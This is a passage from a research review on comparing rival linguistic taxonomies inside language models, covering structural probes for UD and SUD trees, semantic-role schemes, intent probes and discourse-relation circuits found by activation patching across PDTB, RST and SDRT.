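This method is promising for comparing rival taxonomies because the training step needs no labels. A researcher could perturb one sentence about Bob's lunch, then check whether the change spreads to sentences that share its SDRT label or to those that share its RST label. She would have to vary the vocabulary, since Rozner and Shain found that changes in untrained models spread through shared word parts. The result would show how the model generalises from something new, which may differ from what it relies on when processing text.

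Each control excludes a different rival explanation and leaves others open:

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tag for each word, with the probe tested on the same tags | The probe memorised the words | A surface cue that is easy to read |
| Description length | The labels fit only a complicated probe | A surface cue that is easy to read |
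| No passages shared between training and test data | The probe recognised the passages | Cues that recur in new passages |
| Labels shuffled within each connective | The connective predicts the label | Other cues, such as genre |
| Word embeddings or a bag of words | Vocabulary is enough | Word order and format |
| Untrained copy of the network | The architecture or the search method produces the result | Anything learned in training, including cues |
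| Shuffled mapping | Any translation of the labels would do as well | A mapping that removes real conflicts |
| Mechanism from an unrelated task | General machinery does the work | Machinery specific to the test format |
| Removal, compared with random removal | The model ignores the information | Other information removed along with it |
| Repeated searches for a circuit | One lucky circuit happened to transfer | A cue that all the circuits use |

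## Fitting separate probes to rival schemes

The oldest way to compare taxonomies inside a model is to take texts that people have labelled under two schemes, train a separate probe on each set of labels, without transfer, and see which probe does better. This measures how well each scheme fits the model's activations, but not whether a single mechanism underlies both. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2020 and concern grammar and meaning, because linguists had already annotated the same sentences in several ways.

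### Two trees for one sentence

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, its head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a project that annotates many languages in one style, links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions. In "Bob walked to the canteen", UD attaches "canteen" to "walked", and "to" to "canteen". SUD attaches "to" to "walked", and "canteen" to "to". The number of links between words therefore differs:

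| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| "walked" and "canteen" | 1 | 2 |
| "walked" and "to" | 2 | 1 |
| "walked" and "the" | 2 | 3 |
| Height of the tree (links from the top word to the lowest) | 2 | 3 |

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared the two styles in 13 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. They used a structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had introduced the year before. It learns a matrix B that transforms the activations so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree:

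d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

where hᵢ is the activation vector for word i. Training on UD pushes the distance between "walked" and "canteen" towards 1, and training on SUD pushes it towards 2.

Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Kulmizev and colleagues trained another probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. They put the shallowest word at the top, allowed links only from shallower words to deeper ones, and used an algorithm to find the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of words that get the right head. A perfect UD tree for the sentence about Bob would score 60% under SUD, because the two schemes give "to" and "canteen" different heads.

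On average, UD fitted better than SUD from BERT's third layer and ELMo's second layer upwards. In BERT, its lead reached about 3 points at the seventh layer, and 4 points when the probe could use a weighted average of all the layers. For Italian and Japanese, the lead was 10 points or more in the layers where the probes worked best. SUD tended to fit Basque better, while neither scheme was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. Cutting every language's data to the size of the smallest set, 3,664 sentences, hardly changed the gap between the schemes.

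The "preferences" in the title are differences in probe accuracy, and they may have more to do with the shape of the trees than with how the models process grammar. SUD trees are taller than UD trees, averaging 5.91 against 4.20, because function words add links. In Japanese the height rises from 4.40 under UD to 8.18 under SUD, but in Turkish only from 3.01 to 3.37. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's lead at 0.82. This doesn't prove that height is the cause, since languages with many function words would show the same pattern if the probes had some other difficulty with those words.

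Later work makes the height explanation more plausible. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on UD trees for BERT and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell as links got deeper in the tree, and at a depth of 10 the trained probe did about as well as the raw activations. Accuracy also fell as linked words got further apart in the sentence, but that effect should slightly favour SUD, whose links average 3.00 words against 3.14 for UD.

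Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, programs that produce dependency trees, by adjusting BERT to the task. These attached 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD, a difference that could easily be chance. SUD trees are therefore not much harder to recover in general, although the comparison is imperfect because adjusting BERT changes its activations. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025), however, found that with other parsers UD mostly led to better scores than transformed versions of the same trees, and that measures of learnability and complexity couldn't fully explain why. Some of UD's advantage may therefore have nothing to do with language models.

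The SUD trees in this comparison were also converted from the UD trees. Anyone who has the UD tree for Bob's sentence and knows that "to" is a preposition can work out the SUD tree. The two probes were trained to recover nearly the same information in different arrangements, so UD's better fit can't mean that BERT represents the information in UD trees but not the information in SUD trees.

### What a UD probe finds beyond UD

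A scheme can beat its rival and still describe the model poorly. In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl examined a method that builds trees from BERT's own responses to hidden words, without training a probe on human labels. The trees differed from UD in several major ways that had no counterpart in linguistic theory.

Recent studies have also used UD probes to look for distinctions that UD leaves out. UD gives "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" identical trees. Generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, assigns a larger clause after "wanted" than after "seemed". Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on UD and applied them to 33,120 such sentences, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The distances between content words differed as generative syntax predicts,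 but distances to the word "to" did not. However, "seem" and "want" also differ in meaning, which could affect the activations.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, dealt with this problem in 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

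In UD, one link joins the eater to the verb for eating in "see him eat", "expect him to eat" and "think he ate". But in every model, at a majority of layers, the probe put the two words furthest apart in "expect him to eat" and closest together in "think he ate". The extra word "to" could explain the greater distance but not the smaller one. To rule out the meaning of the main verb as the cause, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", and again the words were closer in the version with "he ate".

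Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units that some generative linguists think the grammar completes one at a time. On their account, a phase boundary between two words pushes their activations apart, and a phase that contains both words pulls them together. "He ate" has both a boundary and a shared phase, and the theory doesn't predict which effect should be larger, so they treat phases as one possible explanation.

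Chen and Chin also replaced the activations at a verb like "think" with those from a verb like "expect", and vice versa, without changing the words of the question. If phases explain the distances, this should shift the distance between the eater and the eating verb in one direction, and the distance between "what" and the eater in the other. In eight of the 13 models, all the main shifts were in the predicted direction. This shows that information about the main verb affects later activations, but they leave open whether the model's output depends on the structure they measured.

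These experiments come closer to a transfer test than the comparison of UD and SUD does, because the researchers froze their probes before applying them to distinctions from another theory. They also make it harder to name a winning scheme, because the UD probe responded to differences that no UD annotator would mark. A high score for UD therefore doesn't show that the model makes only the grammatical distinctions that UD makes.

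### Who did what to whom

Rival schemes for semantic roles, which record who does what to whom, are less interchangeable than UD and SUD. PropBank uses numbered roles, whose exact meaning depends on the verb. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as Agent. FrameNet first identifies the type of situation, then assigns roles specific to it. They label a sale like this:

| | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
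|---|---|---|---|
| Ann in "Ann sold Bob a car" | Arg0 | Agent | Seller |
| Bob in "Ann sold Bob a car" | Arg2 | Recipient | Buyer |
| Bob in "Bob bought a car from Ann" | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer |
| Ann in "Bob bought a car from Ann" | Arg2 | Source | Seller |

PropBank groups Ann the seller with Bob the buyer when each is the subject of a sentence, while FrameNet labels Ann a Seller whichever of them is the subject.

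In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) trained probes for all three schemes on multilingual BERT. Within each language, they used the same text for every scheme, which ruled out differences in genre. The English data had 23,900 labelled participants and the German data had 5,500. In English the probes scored 96% for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet. These scores can't be used to rank the schemes, because the PropBank probe had only five possible labels and the FrameNet probe had 189.

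Kuznetsov and Gurevych were more interested in which layers the probes drew on. Each probe learned two sets of layer weights, one for the verb and one for the participant, and each set summed to 1. To interpret these weights, they trained probes on simpler "anchor" tasks, such as identifying a word or its grammatical link to another word, and checked which tasks produced similar weights.

For participants, the probes for all three schemes mostly drew on the same layers as the probe for grammatical links. For English verbs, PropBank's layer profile still resembled the one for grammatical links, but VerbNet's and FrameNet's resembled those for identifying words. This makes sense because a probe can often identify an Arg0 from its position as the subject, but labelling it a Seller or a Buyer requires information about the specific verb.

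The German results show that a probe's profile can depend on how the labels were produced. The German PropBank labels used numbered roles like the English ones, but their verb profile resembled those of VerbNet and FrameNet. Other researchers had produced the German labels by converting FrameNet annotations, keeping the numbers consistent within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that this encouraged the probe to learn groups of verbs. If so, a researcher who knew only that both probes used "PropBank" might have mistaken a difference in labelling for a difference in how BERT handles English and German.

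They also probed ratings of properties, such as whether a participant acted deliberately, which describe participants along dimensions instead of sorting them into categories. Some of these probes used the same layers as the probe for grammatical links, and nearly all of those were for properties typical of agents. Since agents tend to be subjects, this overlap may again reflect grammar as much as meaning.

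More recent work on semantic roles addresses other questions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tracks automatically labeled PropBank-style roles across models with 0.4 to 56.7 million parameters. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares activations with people's judgments of how similar two sentences are. People could base these judgments on who did what to whom, but larger models did not appear to represent these roles any better across their activations. This is compatible with the role probes' high scores, because a trained probe can pick out information that has little effect on the activations' overall similarity.

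### What a speaker wants

The evidence on intent is thinner. In *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, Wu and Xiong (2020) compared 12 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and several trained on conversations. They trained classifiers on the models' activations. They also clustered utterances by the similarity of their activations, without using labels, and measured how well the clusters matched human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.193 for intents and 0.226 for dialogue acts.

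The two sets of labels came from different conversations, so this isn't a comparison of two schemes. The intents were 150 kinds of customer request, such as freezing an account, plus a class for anything else. The dialogue acts were 13 things a booking system does in its replies, such as recommending a hotel. Differences in the speakers, the topics or the number of labels could explain the gap.

The clusters suggest that a model's groupings need not follow any one scheme. In ConveRT, one of the best-performing models, one cluster contained replies with the same function, reporting failed bookings for both restaurants and guest houses, while another contained replies on the same topic, train times.

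Many recent intent probes are meant to catch harmful requests, and their designers usually merge the categories on which rival schemes differ before training. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses a dataset with 12 hazard categories, including violence and self-harm, but reduces the labels to harmful and benign. *Latent Undertow* (2026) combines 29 datasets and labels every message benign or malicious, so scams and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards get the same label. It also tests the probe on datasets left out of training, which is a useful check on whether the probe relies on genre or wording. But as with the merged discourse labels, using only two labels leaves no rival scheme to test.

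*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found directions for harmful intent in 12 models, and they also worked on three benchmarks not used to fit them. However, the direction depended on how the researchers summarised each prompt's activations. One method used the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and another took the highest value of each activation across the prompt. The resulting directions were almost perpendicular, and removing one left the other essentially intact. So even the same labels can produce more than one harmful-intent direction.

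The word "intent" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what a message asks for or why the person wants it. A security researcher and a criminal can type the same request for different reasons. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) therefore separates the text, the intent and the context, and its probes are meant to detect only what the message asks for.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, came closer to isolating a speaker's purpose. In each pair of messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages end with the same words, but their openings show whether the person wants recognition or criticism. On phrasings absent from training, probes identified the intent perfectly at their best layers in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words performed at chance.

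Kwon also tested whether the probes were detecting warmth instead of intent. In new messages that only implied the intent, both warm and neutral openings could suggest a wish for either recognition or criticism. Probes trained on the warm messages scored 63% to 83% on the neutral ones. This design varies intent separately from warmth, a possible confound. A test of rival taxonomies needs the same kind of design, but Kwon's intent labels come from a single taxonomy.

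No published study appears to have trained an intent probe on one scheme's labels, frozen it, and tested it on labels from a scheme that cuts across the first.

### A test with one question

"Can you open the window?" would be a good starting point for such a test. By form it is a yes-or-no question. By function it is usually a request, but it can also be a real question about whether the window opens. A third scheme could sort it by the speaker's goal, for example a cooler room or a window in working order. The situation can vary function and goal separately while the words stay the same:

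| | Goal: a cooler room | Goal: a working window |
|---|---|---|
| Function: request | A guest in a stuffy room asks the host. | A repairman who has just fixed the latch asks the tenant to try it. |
| Function: question | A traveller asks a hotel clerk about a room for August. | A landlord on the phone asks whether the window is still stuck. |

A researcher could vary the form by replacing the question with "I wonder if you can open the window", which is a statement but works in all four situations. That gives eight combinations of form, function and goal. With 100 texts for each combination, she would have 800 texts in which no label predicts another.

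She then freezes a probe she trained to separate requests from questions in ordinary conversations, and compares its answers with all three sets of labels. If it gets 90% of the function labels right and about 50% of the others, it has learned function. If it gets 95% of the form labels right and half of the function labels, it has learned the written form of a question. A score of 75% under all three schemes would be less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can achieve this by giving one answer when at least two of interrogative form, request and cooling apply, and the other answer when they don't.

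To test whether a function probe generalizes across the other schemes' categories, she could train a new one only on questions from people who want a cooler room, then test it on "I wonder if" sentences from people checking a window. She would do the same for goal, training on requests and testing on real questions. If both probes stayed accurate, the activations would carry both distinctions, and she would have no reason to choose one scheme over the other. Words such as "stuffy" could still reveal the goal, so she would need to write many descriptions of each situation and keep some out of training, as Kwon did with phrasings.

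### From better fit to use

When one scheme fits better than another, its labels are easier to extract from those activations with that kind of probe. The choice of method can change the result. In Wu and Xiong's study, GPT-2 was among the worst models when they compared clusters with human labels, but in the middle when they trained classifiers. They suggest that a classifier may be able to separate the labels using GPT-2's activations even though utterances with the same label don't form distinct groups.

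As the removal experiments on BERT showed, information can be easy to extract and still matter little to a model's output. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on UD trees for 32 models, then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs like "Ann helped herself" and "Ann helped himself". Differences in the structural probe's accuracy accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the models' test scores, and even this could have been due to chance. For some of the hardest sentence types, they checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases.

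Agarwal and colleagues compared models under one scheme, so they didn't test whether a model uses the scheme that fits it better. But if a better UD score doesn't predict better grammar, UD's lead of a few points over SUD is weak evidence that BERT relies on UD's arrangement.

Kwon's results show a similar gap within a single model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified with perfect accuracy who wanted recognition, yet the model gave 35% of those people feedback they hadn't asked for. Steering reduced this to 2% when applied several layers after the one where the probe first became perfect. This worked with a direction taken from a probe, after one computed as the difference between two averages had failed. Probes separating people who wanted support from people who wanted practical help scored 71% to 86% across the models. In the two models where Kwon checked steering on this second contrast,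 random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one.

To compare UD and SUD this way, a researcher would look for changes to BERT's activations that alter the distances under one probe but not the other. She might move "canteen" away from "walked" under the UD probe while keeping every SUD distance the same, then make an equally large change that only the SUD probe detects. If the UD changes worsened BERT's predictions of missing words much more than the SUD changes did, she would have evidence that BERT uses UD's arrangement.

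## Discourse: circuits and probes carried across frameworks

Kulmizev and colleagues trained a new probe for each grammatical scheme, but Miao and Kan ran their PDTB circuits on texts from RST and SDRT. This is the most direct test of transfer between rival taxonomies, but how much we can conclude from it depends on the details of the method, because nearly every step involves a connective or a PDTB label.

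### From swapped connectives to circuits

Miao and Kan call their task Completion under Discourse Relation. They gave each of 13 PDTB relations a standard connective and five that signal something else. For Result the standard connective is "so", and the other five include "because", "however" and "for example". A passage keeps its real ending after the standard connective, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote an alternative ending for each of the others. This produced 27,754 items:

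| Texts | Framework | Relations | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | PDTB | 13 | 11,843 |
| GUM, as relabelled in GDTB | PDTB | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM | RST | 17 | 6,805 |
| Catan chat logs | SDRT | 10 | 3,853 |

Their method of swapping signals between the "so" run and the "but" run is called activation patching. The effect of patching a connection *e* is

g(e) = L("but" run, with *e*'s signal from the "so" run) − L("but" run),

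where L measures the model's preference, such as its score for the ending that fits "so" minus its score for the ending that fits "but".

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every connection. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which has half as many layers as the model that Miao and Kan used. Miao and Kan therefore estimated the effect from a gradient, the slope of L as a component's input changes:

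g(e) ≈ (signal in "so" run − signal in "but" run) · (slope of L in "but" run).

Suppose the signal is (3, 1) in the "so" run and (1, 2) in the "but" run, and the slopes are 0.4 and 0.1. The estimate is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the swap should move the model's preference about 0.7 points towards the canteen. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every connection at once.

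The estimate can go wrong because it uses the slope at a single point. If L is flat there but steep a little further on, an important connection gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues average the slope over several points between the two runs, and their circuits were at least as faithful as those found with the single-point slope. Miao and Kan used the single-point slope, so a connection missing from one of their circuits may still be important.

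They averaged the estimates over 32 items for each relation and kept the 1,000 connections with the largest effects in either direction. They repeated each experiment five times with different samples.

Next they merged the circuits into a hierarchy like PDTB's. The circuits for Reason and Result merge into a Contingency circuit of 564 connections, those for Contrast and Concession merge into a Comparison circuit of 568, and merging all 13 circuits leaves 137. The counts fall at each step, so merging evidently keeps only the connections that the circuits share.

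### What a faithfulness score means

Faithfulness, the share of the full model's score gap that a circuit restores, starts below zero. After further training, the model's average gap in favour of the right ending was 7.07 points on the original prompts and 6.59 on the altered ones. A "but" run reverses which ending is right, so before any patching the gap is −6.59, and faithfulness is −6.59 ÷ 7.07, or −93%.

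Hanna and colleagues use a scale that starts at zero, on which the score is the share of the distance from the "but" run to the "so" run that the circuit covers. Applied to Miao and Kan's averages, the two scales compare like this:

| | Score gap | Faithfulness | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | −6.59 | −93% | 0% |
| No preference between endings | 0 | 0% | 48% |
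| Half the full gap | 3.54 | 50% | 74% |
| Nine-tenths of the full gap | 6.36 | 90% | 95% |
| Full model on the "so" prompt | 7.07 | 100% | 100% |

The circuit for "John and Mary went to a bar" levelled off at about 50% faithfulness, but on the second scale it covered roughly three-quarters of the distance. This reduces the PDTB circuits' lead over it from 40 points to about 21.

The score also depends on how researchers test the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare two tests that sound alike. In the first, researchers run the "but" prompt and patch the circuit's connections with "so" signals, as Miao and Kan did. In the second, they run the "so" prompt and patch everything *outside* the circuit with "but" signals. In the first test, components changed by the patched signals pass the change along connections outside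 the circuit. In the second, information about the "so" prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor choices like this can considerably change the scores of well-known circuits. They also surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. So 90% faithfulness with 200 connections means those connections can switch the model from one ending to the other while the rest of the model runs normally. It doesn't mean they could do the task if the rest of the model carried only "but" signals.

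### How well the circuits transferred

Within PDTB, the discourse circuits reached about 90% faithfulness with 200 connections. Randomly chosen connections did almost nothing at that number and began to help only after about 1,000.

Specific circuits generally did better, but not for the two causal relations, Reason and Result. For these, the merged Contingency circuit did at least as well as the specific circuits, and faithfulness was lower overall. Miao and Kan suggest that the model struggles with these relations and that the specific circuits overfit. Their evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore weak for the two labels that PDTB and RST assign differently in the example of Bob and the canteen.

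With few connections, the PDTB circuits were less faithful on the new datasets than each dataset's own circuits, such as one for SDRT's Explanation, but they had nearly caught up by 200 connections. They did worst on SDRT, but even there they reached 50% faithfulness with 100 connections, which, going by the averages above, is enough to reverse the model's preference.

Miao and Kan also ran each PDTB relation's circuit on the other 12 relations and found that overlap between circuits didn't predict faithfulness (a correlation of −0.007). They point out that the overlap was always between 80 and 120 of 200 connections, which leaves little variation to correlate with faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues had already concluded from other tasks that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

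Between datasets, overlap did correlate with faithfulness. From PDTB to GDTB the correlation was 0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the variation. But GDTB uses PDTB's relations, so this figure reflects a change of genre rather than a move to a rival framework.

Miao and Kan report these mismatched tests only within PDTB. The same tests on RST items would have shown whether transfer depends on using the matching circuit. If PDTB's Contrast circuit did nearly as well on RST's causal items as its Reason circuit does, the Reason circuit's success on them would have little to do with causes.

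### The case for a shared representation

The best evidence for Miao and Kan's conclusion is the agreement among several results. The specific circuits beat the merged ones on every new dataset at small sizes, and all of them beat the circuit for John and Mary. After the same training, GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer connections.

The failures on SDRT also seem to reflect differences in genre. Besides the player who typed "yay!!!!!", Miao and Kan describe one who wrote "I'll give clay in return" and then "think clay is in abundance this game", leaving out "I". Both habits are rare in newspapers. With 30 connections, SDRT's own circuits got these items right and the PDTB circuits didn't, and Miao and Kan identified connections that the PDTB circuits lacked.

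They also looked for circuits behind five simpler features of language: synonyms, antonyms, negation, modal verbs and coreference (using "she" for Lisa, for instance). In every framework, the discourse circuits overlapped most with the circuit for modal verbs and least with the one for coreference. Coreference mattered most for relations that expand on a previous statement, which makes sense because such statements tend to be about the same person or thing. Some connections in the upper half of the model belonged to discourse circuits but not to the circuits for any of the five features.

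This pattern was similar for PDTB, GDTB and RST but quite different for SDRT, perhaps because SDRT's chat messages are so short. The agreement between GDTB and RST is weak evidence, since Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) derived one set of labels from the other in *GDTB*. The circuits did worst on SDRT, the only rival framework with its own texts and labels.

### How much the connective explains

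A discourse relation is explicit if the text contains a connective for it, and implicit if readers have to work it out. *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) cites a 2009 classifier that used only the connective and labelled more than 90% of explicit relations correctly. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a benchmark for language models, also treats the two kinds of relation separately, with one task for finding connectives and another for supplying missing ones.

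Miao and Kan added connectives even to passages that had none, so a circuit that responds to "because" would respond to items from all three frameworks.

One connection missing from the PDTB circuits on the Catan items shows how this could work. It runs from the model's input to a component in the first layer. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the connective, so patching this connection affects that component in much the same way as typing the other connective. Miao and Kan suggest that such early connections help with connectives. A circuit can gain faithfulness this way without containing anything that represents a cause, because the rest of the model still runs and processes the new word as usual.

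The further training made GPT-2 much more sensitive to the connective. Miao and Kan first trained GPT-2 only to pick a passage's real next sentence, then tested it on their task. It favored GPT-4o-mini's ending by an average of 0.61 points when the connective called for the real ending, and by 2.01 points when the connective called for the alternative. The machine-written endings therefore had an advantage with either connective, and changing the connective moved the preference by only 1.4 points. After training on PDTB items, changing the connective moved it by 13.66 points (7.07 + 6.59).

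Scores often spread out as a model becomes more confident, so they don't show that nine-tenths of the ability was new. But accuracy also rose, from 46% and 58% on the two kinds of prompt to 80% on both. Much of the behaviour these circuits explain appeared only after training on items that PDTB helped to define. The "own" circuits for RST and SDRT come from the same trained model, so they can't show what the model would have done without PDTB.

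Miao and Kan checked whether GPT-4o-mini's style was responsible for the results. The first author wrote 65 alternative endings by hand, five for each PDTB relation, and the circuits behaved much as before. This suggests that the style of the endings was not responsible, but the handwritten items use the same relations and connectives.

### Blocking the shortcut with "so" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, designed items in which the connective alone doesn't give away the answer. The model has to fill a blank with "able" or "unable". The items work like this:

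| | Bob trained all year | Bob skipped training |
|---|---|---|
| so he was ___ to finish the race | able | unable |
| yet he was ___ to finish the race | unable | able |

A model that used only the word "so" or "yet", or only the first clause, would get half of these right. Bhattacharyya and Wein also added "not" to some first clauses, which reverses the answers again. With no further training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had 0.80. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

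Patching all the activations at the connective, one layer at a time, changed the answer only in the early and middle layers. Patching at the last word of the prompt began to change the answer around layer 15 of 32. This suggests that the model combines the connective with the first clause fairly early, then moves the result to the last word, where it produces the answer. Probes on individual attention heads could also detect whether the first clause was favourable, mostly around layer 10.

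Given these experiments, instruction-tuned models are unlikely to treat "so" as only a cue for one particular answer. But a model doesn't need a concept of cause to fill in the table. It could label the first clause as good or bad news for Bob, keep that label after "so" and reverse it after "yet". This is the XOR function that Méloux and colleagues used in their experiments, applied to words instead of ones and zeros.

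The connective still determines the relation, since every "so" item is causal and every "yet" item is what Bhattacharyya and Wein call antithesis. Under the definitions Demberg and colleagues used, most of the "yet" items would be concessions, because the second half contradicts an expectation. No annotators labelled the items under a second framework, so the study doesn't test transfer between frameworks. It is also small, with 130 generated sentence pairs for training probes and 30 checked pairs for testing.

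Its results on overlap are useful for interpreting Miao and Kan's. Bhattacharyya and Wein listed the 1,000 strongest connections in each condition, using the averaged gradients that Hanna and colleagues recommend:

| What changed between the two lists | Connections shared |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt or none | 51% |
| The same, for sentences with negative verbs | 33.9% |
| Positive or negative verb, no worked examples | 60.8% |
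| Positive or negative verb, two worked examples | 79.4% |

Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the circuit more than reversing the meaning of the first clause did. Miao and Kan's items use the same format in every framework, "Please finish the discourse by choosing one of the two options", so some of the overlap between their circuits probably comes from that sentence. Testing a PDTB circuit on RST items with a different format would show how much of the overlap does.

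### One set of labels for four frameworks

Florian Eichin, Yang Janet Liu and colleagues ran a broader study, *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*. They used 224,281 relations in 13 languages, annotated under PDTB, RST, SDRT and a fourth framework that links segments the way a dependency tree links words. They mapped all the labels to 17 classes, such as Causal, Adversative and Framing, and trained probes on 23 models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters.

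The probes use attention weights instead of activations. For each head, Eichin and colleagues recorded the largest weight within the first segment, the largest within the second, and the largest from the second segment back to the first. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers for each pair of segments. A small network with 512 hidden units predicts the class from those numbers.

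The best probe, on Aya-23-35B, averaged 58.2% across the datasets, and the worst, on the smallest BLOOM model, averaged 38.1%. For comparison, DisCoDisCo, a classifier designed for the task, averaged 47.9% when trained on all the datasets together and 65.7% when trained separately on each. The Aya probe, in contrast, usually did at least as well when trained on all the languages as when trained on one, and its accuracy for Turkish rose by 6.9 points.

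This is good evidence that discourse information carries over between languages, but much weaker evidence that it carries over between frameworks, because Eichin and colleagues divided the data by language and never held a framework out. In ten of the 13 languages, all the texts are labelled under a single framework, so language and framework change together. A probe trained only on English got 45.3% on French, whose texts all have SDRT labels, but the English data already included SDRT labels from the Catan chats. A better test with the same data would be to train a probe only on the English PDTB texts and test it on the English RST texts, then do the reverse.

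The probe's errors hint at what she might find. It mislabelled most Comparison items, which point out a similarity, as Adversative, which covers contrasts. Some of the original datasets don't separate similarities from differences, so the probe had learned from mixed labels. It also confused Elaboration with Framing and Explanation. These three differ partly in what the writer is trying to do for the reader, and the frameworks treat that purpose differently.

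The 17 classes also disagree with the table that Miao and Kan used to translate labels into PDTB:

| Original label | Miao and Kan's PDTB label | Its class in the unified set | Class of the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRT Continuation | Conjunction | Topic-change | Structuring |
| SDRT Parallel | Conjunction | Topic-change | Structuring |
| SDRT Correction | Concession | Adversative | Topic-adjustment |
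| RST background | Conjunction | Topic-change | Framing |
| RST comment | Reason | Causal or Explanation | Evaluation |

In each row, Miao and Kan count two labels as equivalent, while Eichin and colleagues put them in different classes. If PDTB's Conjunction circuit works on SDRT's Continuation, it has recognised the same relation in both frameworks according to Miao and Kan's table, but two different relations according to Eichin and colleagues'. Conjunction is a poor test in any case, because it is one of the two relations on which the circuit for John and Mary did at least as well as the discourse circuits.

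A 2025 competition used a similar design on a larger scale, with 17 somewhat different labels, 38 collections of texts and six frameworks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters that labelled 76% of the relations correctly. They warn that annotators of different collections may use the same label in subtly different ways, so they named the framework, language and collection in the prompt. Leaving these names out made little difference to most collections. This might mean that the labels are interchangeable, or that the model recognised the collections from their texts, as models often can. The texts include chats from games of Catan and articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, which are easy to tell apart.

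Their highest score was 97%, on a Thai collection in which every relation has a connective. The lowest was 53%, on a Czech collection. The Thai collection also has far more training data and uses only 12 of the 17 labels, so connectives don't fully explain the gap.

### The missing control

Nobody has yet shown that a circuit found under one framework works on a rival framework's implicit relations, which no connective signals. That test would show whether the circuit tracks the discourse relation or just the word that usually signals it. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) describes implicit relations as harder for both people and machines. Liu, Aoyama and colleagues trained a classifier on PDTB, and it correctly labelled 68% of GDTB's explicit relations but only 40% of its implicit ones. Its accuracy on implicit relations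 was 72% in news and 11% in conversations.

The researcher needs passages that were already implicit when annotators labelled them, because deleting the connectives from existing items can change the relation readers infer. Liu, Wan and Strube removed the connectives from 100 explicit PDTB passages and had two trained students label what was left. The label changed in 37 cases. In one passage, a bank's stock plummeted and "then" its managers recommended suspending the dividend. Without "then", readers tend to take the suspension as the reason for the fall. A circuit that failed on such items might be responding correctly to the changed relation. PDTB has 21,781 implicit passages and GDTB has 4,503.

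Miao and Kan came close to this in an experiment on social bias. They used 100 short texts, written by GPT-4o-mini, that put two statements side by side with no connective, as in "Girls like math" followed by "Boys like sports". They disrupted one circuit at a time with signals from an unrelated sentence and measured how far the model's output moved towards completing that sentence. Disrupting the comparison circuits had its full effect within 50 connections, while disrupting the equivalence circuits took 100. Disrupting the conjunction circuits had little effect.

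This is some evidence that the comparison circuits do more than pass along connectives, because the texts contained none. But these circuits might carry more of the sentence's content than the others do. The experiment also can't show transfer across frameworks, because no annotators had labelled the texts under any of them.

A proper version could make the connective the answer instead of part of the question. The model reads "Bob is hungry. He goes to the canteen" and chooses whether "so" or "but" fits between the sentences. In the paired prompt Bob is full, so the answer changes from "so" to "but", and neither passage contains a connective. The researcher uses implicit PDTB passages to find a circuit, freezes it, and runs it on implicit passages from RST. If the model needs training to follow the instructions, the training task should be unrelated to discourse.

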